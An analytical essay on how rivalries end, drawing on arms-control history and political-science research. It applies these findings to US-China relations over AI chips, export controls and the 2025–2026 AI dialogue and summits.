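The history of nuclear test monitoring suggests an order for this work. In 1959 the United States began Project Vela, a programme to detect Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union, so it needed no Soviet permission. In 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, while the Reagan administration was still refusing to join Gorbachev's test moratorium. The two governments did not measure explosions at each other's test sites until 1988, after the INF Treaty.

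Governments could do much of the equivalent work on AI during a rivalry. Each can register its own chips, improve its intelligence on the other's data centres, and pay for sensors and tamper-proof processors. Companies can test these devices at home and publish the flaws they find. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading American AI developers asked Washington for help with such tools (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Researchers from rival countries can also compare ideas without using their governments' secrets. Chinese and Western scholars are already doing so in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November.

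Other tasks depend more on relations between the two countries. Their engineers would need to examine each other's security designs, watch the production of monitoring devices and hold trial inspections at working data centres. A government that expects an attack, or new trade restrictions aimed at whatever inspectors find, will not allow this. It might allow trial inspections at a small civilian site whose chips are already well known, where an inspector could learn little else.

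Such preparation can cause alarm. A register of a rival's data centres is useful for checking an agreement, but it is also a list of targets. If a government develops its monitoring tools in secret, its rival may reasonably assume they are meant for espionage or sabotage. Publishing the designs and inviting the rival's engineers to criticise them would reduce that suspicion and help the tools win acceptance later.

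## Which approaches, and which leaders, have ended rivalries?

The 1963 test ban and the 1987 missile treaty each have several plausible explanations, and a single case is not enough to establish which is right. Political scientists have therefore compared many disputes to see which approaches tend to succeed. Most of this research covers crises, in which governments exchange threats for days or months, and much less of it follows a rivalry to its end.

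### Bullying, yielding and reciprocating

In *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, Leng and Wheeler (1979) examined 20 serious disputes between pairs of states in the twentieth century. They sorted each government's conduct into one of four strategies. A bullying government responds to refusal with harsher threats, and an appeasing one with larger concessions. A government using trial and error repeats what worked last time and changes what did not. A reciprocating government meets threats with threats and concessions with concessions, and may occasionally make a concession first. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war.

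A later statistical study, *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* (Leng, 1993), found that reciprocating worked better when a government showed its resolve before offering any cooperation, combined firmness with flexibility, and stated its intentions openly. Osgood also wanted governments to announce their intentions, but his plan begins with a friendly step. They may differ because Leng studied crises, in which the rival has already made a threat and an early concession looks like surrender. A concession in calmer times need not look that way.

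Paul Huth reached a similar conclusion in *Extended Deterrence and the Prevention of War* (1988), which covers 58 occasions between 1885 and 1984 when a state tried to stop an attack on an ally or client. Deterrence succeeded in 34, meaning the attacker neither used major force nor got its way by threatening to. Success was more likely when the defender refused to give in to threats but offered to compromise if the attacker did too. Deterrence failed more often if, in the previous confrontation between the two states, the defender had backed down or had refused all compromise and forced the attacker into a humiliating retreat.

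Other scholars dispute which events belong in such a list. In 1990, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined an earlier version and thought that most of its cases did not involve deterrence, partly because they saw little evidence that the supposed attacker had intended to attack.

These studies measure whether a government got through a crisis without war or defeat. A government that wants its rival's help in ten years needs to know the later effects of threats. Trager (2024) notes in *Long-Term Consequences of Aggressive Diplomacy* that scholars have studied these effects much less because it is hard to connect events so far apart. One exception is Leng (1983), which followed six pairs of evenly matched states through three successive crises each. A state that had fared badly in one crisis usually bargained more coercively in the next. Like Huth's finding about humiliated attackers,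 this suggests that successful pressure can make the next negotiation harder.

### Do rivals return cooperation?

Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) looks beyond crises to relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about four decades. They used databases of events reported in newspapers, scored from very hostile to very friendly, to test whether a change in one government's behaviour tended to precede a similar change in another's. They found that the three powers returned cooperation to some extent, but that each tended to keep behaving as it had before, so a single friendly act could easily have little effect. Goldstein and Freeman took this as support for a patient version of Osgood's GRIT, in which a government keeps making friendly moves before it expects much in return.

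If governments return cooperation, they probably return hostility too, so the same finding is also a reason for caution about pressure. But newspapers report many small acts, such as visits and speeches, and a government that returns a visit may still refuse to limit its weapons. Two governments may also become friendlier at the same time for an outside reason, such as a shared fear of a third country. And a rival that cooperates because it expects a reward reveals little about its aims, as Haynes and Yoder's model of reciprocity shows.

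### How rivals became partners

Kupchan (2010), in *How Enemies Become Friends*, studies how states reach a stable peace, in which they no longer plan for war with each other. The book compares 20 cases, including failed attempts, from medieval Switzerland to modern south-east Asia. Kupchan describes four phases. First, one state makes a concession that leaves it open to exploitation. If the rival responds in kind, both begin to show restraint routinely. Trade and contact between the two societies then grow, and finally leaders and publics start to describe the other country as a friend.

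The state that makes the opening concession usually faces more threats than it can handle and wants one fewer enemy. It is also usually the stronger of the two. Being cheated does less harm to a strong state, and its concession is less likely to look like submission. Kupchan adds that a state will take this risk only if it has some sign that its rival is not bent on conquest.

Britain's reconciliation with the United States is Kupchan's main example. In 1895 Washington demanded that Britain submit a border dispute in South America to arbitration. Britain had commitments all over the world and could not take on another confrontation, so it agreed and also accepted the American claim to a special role in the Western Hemisphere. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch* says that within 11 years, people in both countries regarded a war between them as fratricide.

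Kupchan concludes that "accommodation, not confrontation, is essential for successful rapprochement" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Enemies Into Friends*). Rapprochement means that former rivals establish peaceful working relations. American Diplomacy's 2011 review of his book *How Enemies Become Friends* reports that he also found that political accommodation almost always came before closer economic ties. If so, relaxing trade limits while political disputes continue is unlikely to end a rivalry by itself.

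Kupchan's study cannot show that force never works, because he deliberately excluded cases in which peace came from armed coercion or from war and occupation, such as American relations with Germany and Japan after 1945. This weakens the claim that accommodation is essential. The British case also weakens it, since Britain accommodated the United States only after Washington had made a demand that carried a risk of war.

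Reviewers raised further objections to Kupchan's book in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012). Seva Gunitsky asked how many unilateral concessions had led to war instead of peace, since the book does not count them. Gunitsky also argued that none of the book's three successful security communities (groups of states with shared rules for keeping the peace) began with such a concession. Stacie Goddard thought Britain's strategic weakness explained most of its reconciliation with the United States and that talk of a common identity added little. Kupchan replied that Gunitsky had dismissed the theory on the basis of three cases out of 20, but accepted that the book said too little about what leads governments to risk making concessions.

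Only five of the 20 cases are rapprochements between pairs of states, the kind of change most relevant to two rival powers. Three succeeded: Britain and the United States, Norway and Sweden, and Argentina and Brazil. Britain and Japan drifted apart again after 1902, and so did China and the Soviet Union after 1949. Five cases are too few to show how often a concession works, though they can suggest how a rivalry may end.

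### Why success rates can mislead

Governments choose conciliation when they already expect it to work, which makes any comparison of success rates between conciliation and pressure unreliable. Suppose there are 100 disputes with receptive rivals and 100 with unreceptive ones. Conciliation and pressure are equally effective, each succeeding 70% of the time with a receptive rival and 20% of the time with an unreceptive one. If governments can partly tell which kind of rival they face, and mostly conciliate the receptive ones, conciliation will have a higher overall success rate even though it works no better than pressure.

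| | Receptive rivals | Unreceptive rivals | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciliation | 56 successes in 80 attempts | 4 successes in 20 attempts | 60% |
| Pressure | 14 successes in 20 attempts | 16 successes in 80 attempts | 30% |

Conciliation appears to be twice as effective as pressure, although the choice of approach made no difference in any dispute. Kupchan's requirement that a state first see some sign that its rival is harmless creates this false impression.

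The bias could also make pressure look more effective than it is. A weak government may conciliate because it has no alternative, then lose for reasons unrelated to conciliation. A crisis dataset also leaves out disputes that governments settled before they became crises, through early concessions or untested threats. Leng found that the governments most likely to reciprocate were democracies that were defending the status quo or had already changed it in their favour. Those governments may have been well placed to avoid defeat whatever they did.

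Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as military strength, but not for a private message or an intelligence report that persuaded a leader to try conciliation. The studies are most useful where they agree despite using different methods. Leng and Huth both found that firmness combined with an offer to compromise worked better than unyielding threats or simple concession, at least after a crisis had begun.

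### Hawks, doves and voters

An approach also needs a leader who can carry it out. Political scientists use "hawks" for leaders who favour coercion and confrontation, and "doves" for those who favour compromise.

Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, uses a two-round game much like Kydd's but adds voters. In one of the two states, the leader faces an election between the rounds, so a leader whose attempt at cooperation fails may lose office to someone who will not try again. Cooperating makes a hawk look more moderate, which appeals to voters in the centre, but it confirms the suspicion that a dove would cooperate with anyone. Moderate hawks therefore do best in the model, since extreme hawks never try to cooperate.

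Voters also know less than their leaders about foreign affairs, so they treat a leader's choice as evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose voters think a deal with the rival has a 40% chance of being good for their country, and the leader knows whether it would be.

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of proposing a deal if it would be good | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of proposing a deal if it would be bad | 80% | 5% |
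| Voters' confidence in a deal once the leader proposes it | 45% | 87% |
| Overall chance that the leader proposes a good deal | 40% | 20% |
| Overall chance that the leader proposes a bad deal | 48% | 3% |

If voters require more than 50% confidence, only the hawk can win their support, and there is a 20% chance of a good deal. If they will accept 45%, the dove is twice as likely as the hawk to deliver a good deal but far more likely to deliver a bad one. The hawk's advantage comes from reluctance, which also makes the hawk miss half of the good opportunities.

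### The Mattes and Weeks experiments

Surveys can avoid the selection problem because researchers randomly assign whether an imaginary leader conciliates. In April and May 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans about a fictional president in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the two countries were competing in the Arctic. Some respondents read that the president was a hawk, and others read that he was a dove. Half then learned that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, while the other half learned that he had left policy unchanged.

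Conciliation raised disapproval of the dovish president by 35 percentage points, but of the hawkish one by only 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, but the dove more. If China responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk but still punished the dove.

Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they thought a conciliatory hawk was a moderate. These are the two explanations in the models above. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019), the journal article on this research, describes the earlier evidence for a hawk's advantage as mixed. However, respondents knew the president in the survey only from a one-line description. Americans judging a real president also have party loyalties and years of impressions, so the advantage might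 be smaller.

Popularity at home also does not produce an agreement abroad. Mattes and Weeks expected President Trump to benefit from a hawkish reputation. He met the North Korean leader three times in 2018 and 2019, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

### How a rival sees hawks and doves

The other country may respond better to a dove than to a hawk. In two surveys in 2021, more than 4,500 American adults read about a fictional Russian leader who announced that Russia would close one of its Arctic bases. In the first scenario, where the United States was the stronger power in the region, about 46% of respondents wanted to close American bases in return if the leader was a dove, compared with about 30% if he was a hawk. They were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that a dove wanted peace.

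In the second scenario, Russia was stronger, and fewer than 20% of respondents wanted to respond in kind to either leader. If Russia closed seven of its nine bases instead of one, average support rose from 18% to 44%. The size of the concession therefore mattered more than the leader's reputation when respondents felt weak. But larger concessions did not clearly narrow the gap between hawks and doves, so a hawk may have a harder time reassuring a rival even when conceding more.

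A rival may also make concessions to keep a dove in office. Joe Clare's *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that doves have more bargaining power when their domestic opponents are hawkish, because the other government fears a less accommodating successor.

Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, points out that most of this research assumes leaders face elections, while most rivalries involve at least one leader who does not. A dictator has less need to persuade the public, so a dovish one can make bold offers without fear of losing a vote. Goldfien therefore expects rapprochement to be most likely between a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove, as with Reagan and Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who made peace in 1979. Both pairs succeeded, and Goldfien chose them partly because they fit this pattern, so they help explain how such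 a pairing can work but not how often it does.

### Nixon and China

Richard Nixon built his career on opposing communism. When he took office in 1969, the United States had no diplomatic relations with the communist government in Beijing and had banned nearly all trade with China since the Korean War. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had largely kept this policy, partly because they feared that Republicans would accuse them of weakness.

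Nixon began with small steps. In 1969 his administration eased restrictions on travel, let tourists bring home $100 worth of Chinese goods and ended the navy's regular patrols of the Taiwan Strait. In June 1971 he lifted the trade embargo, and in July he announced that he would go to China. He met Mao Zedong in Beijing in February 1972. The two governments issued a joint statement that left their dispute over Taiwan unresolved, but the United States said it would eventually withdraw its forces from the island.

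In 1972 Mao told Nixon that he "preferred rightists", as Goldfien recounts. Nixon agreed that in America the right could do what the left only talked about. John Ashbrook, a conservative congressman, ran against Nixon for the Republican nomination that year, partly over China. Ashbrook won only about a tenth of the vote in New Hampshire, and Nixon was re-elected in a landslide.

The story fits the theory, but Nixon had other advantages. By May 1971 more Americans favoured admitting communist China to the United Nations than opposed it, so a Democrat might have managed an opening too. Mao also had a strong reason to respond. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and several of China's senior marshals had advised him that the Soviet Union was now the greater danger. Two decades of American embargo had not produced an agreement, but the new Soviet threat made one attractive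 within three years. Nixon recognised the opportunity and offered concessions he could have reversed.

Mao is hard to describe as a dove, so under Goldfien's theory he and Nixon would have had only a moderate chance of success. The theory is probabilistic, however, and one exception does not refute it. The two countries also did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1979, under Jimmy Carter, a Democrat with a much more conciliatory reputation than Nixon's.

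### How tension affects who decides

Keeping up pressure may change who leads both countries, because voters who feel threatened often turn to hawks. Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found in 2008 that a deadly terrorist attack in an Israeli locality within three months of an election raised right-wing parties' share of the local vote by about 1.35 percentage points. Terrorism is a more direct threat than a technological rivalry, so the effect of export controls or missile tests could be quite different.

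The invented example above shows when such a shift would help. Suppose tension raises the chance that a hawk wins the next election from 50% to 70%. If only a hawk can get a deal approved, the chance of a good deal rises from 10% to 14%. If voters would accept a deal from either leader, the chance falls from 30% to 26%, because hawks propose fewer deals. But tension may also make the rival less willing to offer acceptable terms. If it cuts the chance that a good deal is available from 40% to 20%, the chance of reaching one falls from 10% to 7%, even where only hawks can win approval. Pressure that makes the rival more willing to settle would have the opposite effect.

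Conciliation by a dove risks being reversed. President Obama restored diplomatic relations with Cuba in 2015, and from 2017 Trump reimposed many of the restrictions Obama had eased, though the embassies stayed open. Leaders who get nothing in return are especially vulnerable. Research cited by Goldfien finds that the public punishes leaders who seem to cooperate too much with a rival, while Han notes that a positive response from the rival raises support for conciliation and strengthens moderate leaders. A government that hopes to deal with a dove in the other country therefore has reason to reciprocate that leader's first concession quickly.

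Agreements made by hawks can also collapse. Nixon signed and vouched for the ABM Treaty, and Reagan did the same for the INF Treaty. Later Republican presidents withdrew from both because they thought the treaties no longer served American interests.

A dove can gain some of a hawk's credibility by appointing hawkish advisers or winning the support of military leaders, as Kennedy did for the test ban. This support usually requires concessions. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Schultz argued in 2018 that dovish presidents have to give more to hawks at home than hawkish presidents do to get arms treaties approved. To win Republican votes for the New START treaty with Russia in 2010, Obama promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. Such spending may help win Senate approval for a treaty but also give the rival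 new reasons to doubt the government that signed it.

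## What has happened between the United States and China over AI?

The United States began restricting China's AI industry shortly before ChatGPT was released. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the country needed "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The administration therefore meant the controls to protect a lead and did not offer to trade them for an agreement on AI safety. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony.

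Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with slower chips that fell just within the limits. The United States tightened the limits in October 2023. A month later President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in California and agreed to hold official talks on AI.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans described the greatest shared risks while the Chinese complained about chip controls. Both accounts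 are American, and chips may have been the most important subject for Beijing. That July, Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

The two governments did cooperate when they had to give up little. In 2024 each backed a United Nations resolution on AI that the other had proposed. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each side already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. Two weeks later Washington restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the next day Beijing banned exports to the United States of several metals used in electronics.

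### Rare earths and the Busan truce

In 2025 China used rare earths as leverage of its own. These 17 metals are used in products such as powerful magnets for cars and weapons, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, shortages halted some car production in the United States and elsewhere.

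Washington had also stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, to China, but it reversed that decision in July. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the ban had been leverage in the trade talks. China could reasonably conclude that some controls were negotiable, even if Washington had justified them on national security grounds.

The two countries escalated a second time in the autumn. The United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced controls on more rare earths, which would cover some foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese material by value. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year and cut a tariff.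 China suspended the October controls and promised to buy soybeans, but kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April.

Each side mostly won the removal of measures that the other had recently imposed. This resembles the earlier example in which pressure lowered both states' no-deal payoffs equally, so neither gained better terms. But China had shown that it could make the United States suspend an export control, which gave China a reason to use rare earths as leverage again.

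In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. He did not ask China for anything on AI safety in return.

### The three summits of 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the return of AI talks to 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could strengthen their defences. Its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

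In May Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said it would cover ways to keep "nonstate actors" from obtaining powerful models. The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip controls.

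Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026), but Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two governments still agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

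The White House announced a dialogue with China on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use that term. But the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI".

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip limits again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump said afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent then said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent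 says* (2026)).

### What have the two governments promised?

None of these commitments is a treaty, and none provides for inspection or a penalty.

| Date | Commitment | What the governments have left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue | Whether it will ever discuss limits |
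| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what must follow a warning |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | What the minimum is |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Which decisions, and what involvement means |

The incident channel could be useful even between hostile governments. If an AI system developed in one country attacked computers in the other, a quick warning might prevent the victim from treating an accident as an act of war. Bessent said the dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger a warning. The governments also had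 not announced who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but news reports mention no separate session of officials or technical experts. So the September session is the only one clearly on record since the dialogue began.

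In describing the military commitment, Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version would allow much more automation. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the commitment would work. McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military area in which the two countries gave up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen commitment seems to contradict this, though neither side has given up much if a commander's approval at the start of an operation is enough to satisfy it.

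Such promises, like Gorbachev's test moratorium, are weak signals of good intentions because a hostile government might make them almost as readily as a benign one.

### Did pressure bring about the talks?

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, says American leverage made the talks possible. The chip controls certainly gave Beijing something it wanted to discuss. The refusal to share Mythos may also have made China more worried about falling behind, in which case some of the leverage would come from the American lead in AI, not just from chips.

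But McGuire, who also favours pressure, writes that the Chinese government had "long sought" a dialogue on AI safety. If so, pressure was not needed to get China to attend. The larger change in 2026 may have been in Washington, where Mythos had made the danger of AI cyberattacks much harder to ignore. And an American official proposed the incident channel.

The timing doesn't settle the question, because periods of cooperation and pressure overlapped.

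| Period | Pressure | Cooperation or easing |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tighter American chip limits | Agreement to hold AI talks |
| November–December 2024 | American limits on memory, Chinese ban on metals | Statement on nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | Tariffs, H20 ban, rare-earth controls | H20 sales resume, Busan truce, approval of H200 sales |
| May–September 2026 | Most existing chip controls continue | AI dialogue and incident channel |
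| November 2026 | Tighter American chip limits | "Minimum guardrails" and the military commitment |

The two governments have cooperated on AI three times within weeks of new American chip limits. New pressure therefore does not always prevent modest cooperation, though both sides may have wanted these steps anyway. They held no official AI dialogue in 2025, the year of the worst trade conflict, and resumed talks after the truce and the approval of H200 sales. Easing might partly explain why talks resumed, but so might Mythos, which appeared in the same period.

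Other causes contributed. Both governments wanted oil to flow through the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran crisis and wanted to extend their trade truce. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought progress on farm trade could help build trust because farm trade was an easier issue than AI or chips. Trump's party had just lost midterm elections, including in farming states. The November chip limits followed a spying scandal that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign, so domestic politics may explain their timing better than any plan to gain leverage in Shenzhen.

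### Maximum pressure with narrow talks

McGuire wants the United States to discuss AI safety with China while closing every gap in its export controls. McGuire argues that Beijing mainly fears falling further behind and treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. As long as China thinks it can catch up, it will refuse serious limits. But if the American lead became large and kept growing, China would see American AI as a grave threat. It would then accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on America's, and it would comply for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating. McGuire puts the American lead at eight months and thinks tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months.

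China has not yet faced such a policy, because Washington has alternated between tightening controls and approving sales. The November limits come closer, since China's ability to rent American chips abroad was one of the gaps McGuire wanted to close. But Bessent said after the summit that Chinese companies could still buy the H200 under licence.

The plan has a weakness as a way to reach an agreement. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks, so China could not end them by accepting limits on its AI. In return it would get a promise of restraint from the United States, and it would have to trust the United States to keep that promise when a two-year lead gave it the least reason to hold back. The fear meant to make China negotiate could also make it steal more technology, spend more on its own chips or, in the worst case, consider a preventive attack.

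McGuire could answer that the alternatives are worse. Selling China the chips it wants would close the gap at once and leave the United States dependent on Chinese goodwill. Waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis would mean relying on a disaster frightening enough to change minds but not bad enough to destroy either country.

### Trading chips for cooperation

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, would trade the chip controls for a joint effort to stop dangerous AI from spreading. The trade would give China a direct reason to comply, and both governments would benefit if terrorists and criminals could not obtain powerful models.

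The exchange would be uneven because China could stop cooperating and keep the chips. Renting out computing power or releasing chips in stages would limit this risk. But deciding whether China had done enough would still be hard, especially since Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models and would lose influence abroad if they stopped.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects any "chips for safety" deal and wants talks limited to the most extreme risks. Singer thinks such talks have a better chance than in 2024 because China now takes these risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder called its results similar to Anthropic's own. Singer suggests that the two governments could compare ways of testing models before release,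 but should not share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that get a model to reveal dangerous information.

In a Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander also want technical talks, though they would not call them a negotiation. Each government would explain how it handles a risk such as AI-assisted hacking, and the other could adopt any methods it found useful. Neither would make its own safety work conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone discussing red lines and limits on releasing models until these exchanges had built some trust. Like McGuire and Singer, they would keep chip controls out of the discussion.

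This approach is the easiest to start because neither side has to give up anything it values. For the same reason, it can produce only the precautions each government is willing to take alone. After such an exchange, a company might adopt a better test for biological risks, but a government that feared losing the race would not slow down. If racing is the main danger, the talks are useful mostly as preparation for a later agreement.

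### Is trust or leverage scarcer?

An agreement probably requires that China have a reason to want a deal and that each side believe the other will keep it. Writers on online forums about AI risk disagree about which of these the United States lacks more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that China will want a deal and, independently, a 20% chance that the two sides will trust each other enough to sign one. The chance of an agreement is then 12%. Pressure that raised the chance of China wanting a deal to 80% would raise the chance of an agreement to 16%, while reassurance that raised the chance of sufficient trust to 40% would raise it to 24%. If the same pressure also lowered the chance of sufficient trust to 15%, the chance of an agreement would stay at 12%. Raising trust helps more in this example because it starts lower. Someone who thinks China has little interest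 in limits would start with different numbers and could reach the opposite conclusion.

The writers also disagree about whether the controls are worthwhile if no deal ever comes. Suppose a deal is worth 100 to the United States, and having neither a deal nor controls is worth 0. Without controls, the chance of a deal is 30%, so the expected value is 30. Controls lower that chance to 20% but give the United States a larger lead, which has some value even without a deal. If the lead is worth 20, the expected value with controls is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36, so controls are the better policy. If it is worth only 5, the expected value is 24, so they are worse than no controls. The two policies are equal when the lead is worth 12.5.

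Much of the argument over chip controls is about how valuable a lead is. People who expect the leading country to use its extra time on safety will value a lead highly, while those who expect it to keep racing will value it less, and might even consider it harmful if the race made a disaster more likely. Someone can therefore support the controls while believing that they make an agreement less likely, or oppose them while accepting that they slow China down.

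### How Chinese officials and scholars see the dispute

Chinese officials often present the controls as unfair competition. In 2023 Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, compared them to making one side wear an outdated swimsuit in a swimming race. He was milder in November 2026, when he spoke at the same event as Bessent. He said that "the future is bright, the road is winding", and that the two countries should make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported the speech in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

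Beijing also wants AI discussed in a wider forum than its talks with Washington. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that China valued the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for developing AI that benefits people widely, in the translation used by The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In a larger forum, China could more easily argue that other countries should have access to AI, and Washington would have more trouble confining the discussion to safety.

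Some Chinese leaders and scholars have spoken about the dangers of AI. At Davos in January 2025, the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said of AI that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. The following month Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris that relations with the United States were deteriorating as AI advanced, and that this hurt efforts to manage the risks. Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, has joined Western researchers in calling for limits on AI that governments can verify.

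Chinese military writers are more suspicious. McGuire cites strategists in the People's Liberation Army who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They think Gorbachev's concessions weakened the Soviet Union, and they treat this as a warning. Unrelated disputes could also stop progress on AI. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

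Public statements are poor evidence of what Xi would accept in private, but China's conduct has changed in one respect. At Geneva in 2024, its delegation wanted to discuss chips, whereas in September 2026 it took part in AI talks that excluded them. China may have come to care more about safety, as Singer suggests. It may also have been able to raise chips elsewhere, since the AI session was part of a larger trade negotiation, or it may have decided that American chips were no longer worth asking for.

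### Is American chip leverage wasting away?

The American position depends on China wanting chips that it cannot make. Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. American restrictions caused much of that fall, but Beijing also contributed. After Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the company about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In November 2026 Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" for the more powerful H200 as China tried to build its own chips.

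A Chinese company has reason to hesitate to buy American chips even if they are better. Suppose it would gain 60 from building its systems around Nvidia chips if supplies continued, but lose 40 if Washington cut them off. It should buy only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 60%. At a 20% chance, its average gain is 40, and at 50% it is only 10. Each American reversal therefore makes an offer of chips less attractive and gives China more reason to replace them. Some American officials have wanted to sell weaker chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but that works only if the developers expect a steady supply.

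China is still far from replacing American chips. McGuire estimates that in 2026 it will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies, and Bessent thinks its chips are "probably many years behind". The future gap in computing power depends on how fast each side's output grows. The table starts from McGuire's figure and assumes that American output doubles every year.

| Yearly growth of Chinese output | Chinese output compared with American after five years | Time until it is half as large |
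|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2% | Never |
| Triples | 15% | 7.9 years |
| Quadruples | 64% | 4.6 years |

These rates are illustrative, and China may not need half as much computing power as the United States to build dangerous AI. It can also concentrate its chips in a few companies, and it still obtains some American computing power by other means. But the table shows why observers can disagree about whether waiting helps Washington. If Chinese output grows only as fast as American output, the absolute gap widens every year and waiting strengthens the American position. If Chinese output grows much faster, Washington could get more in exchange for easing the controls now than it could later.

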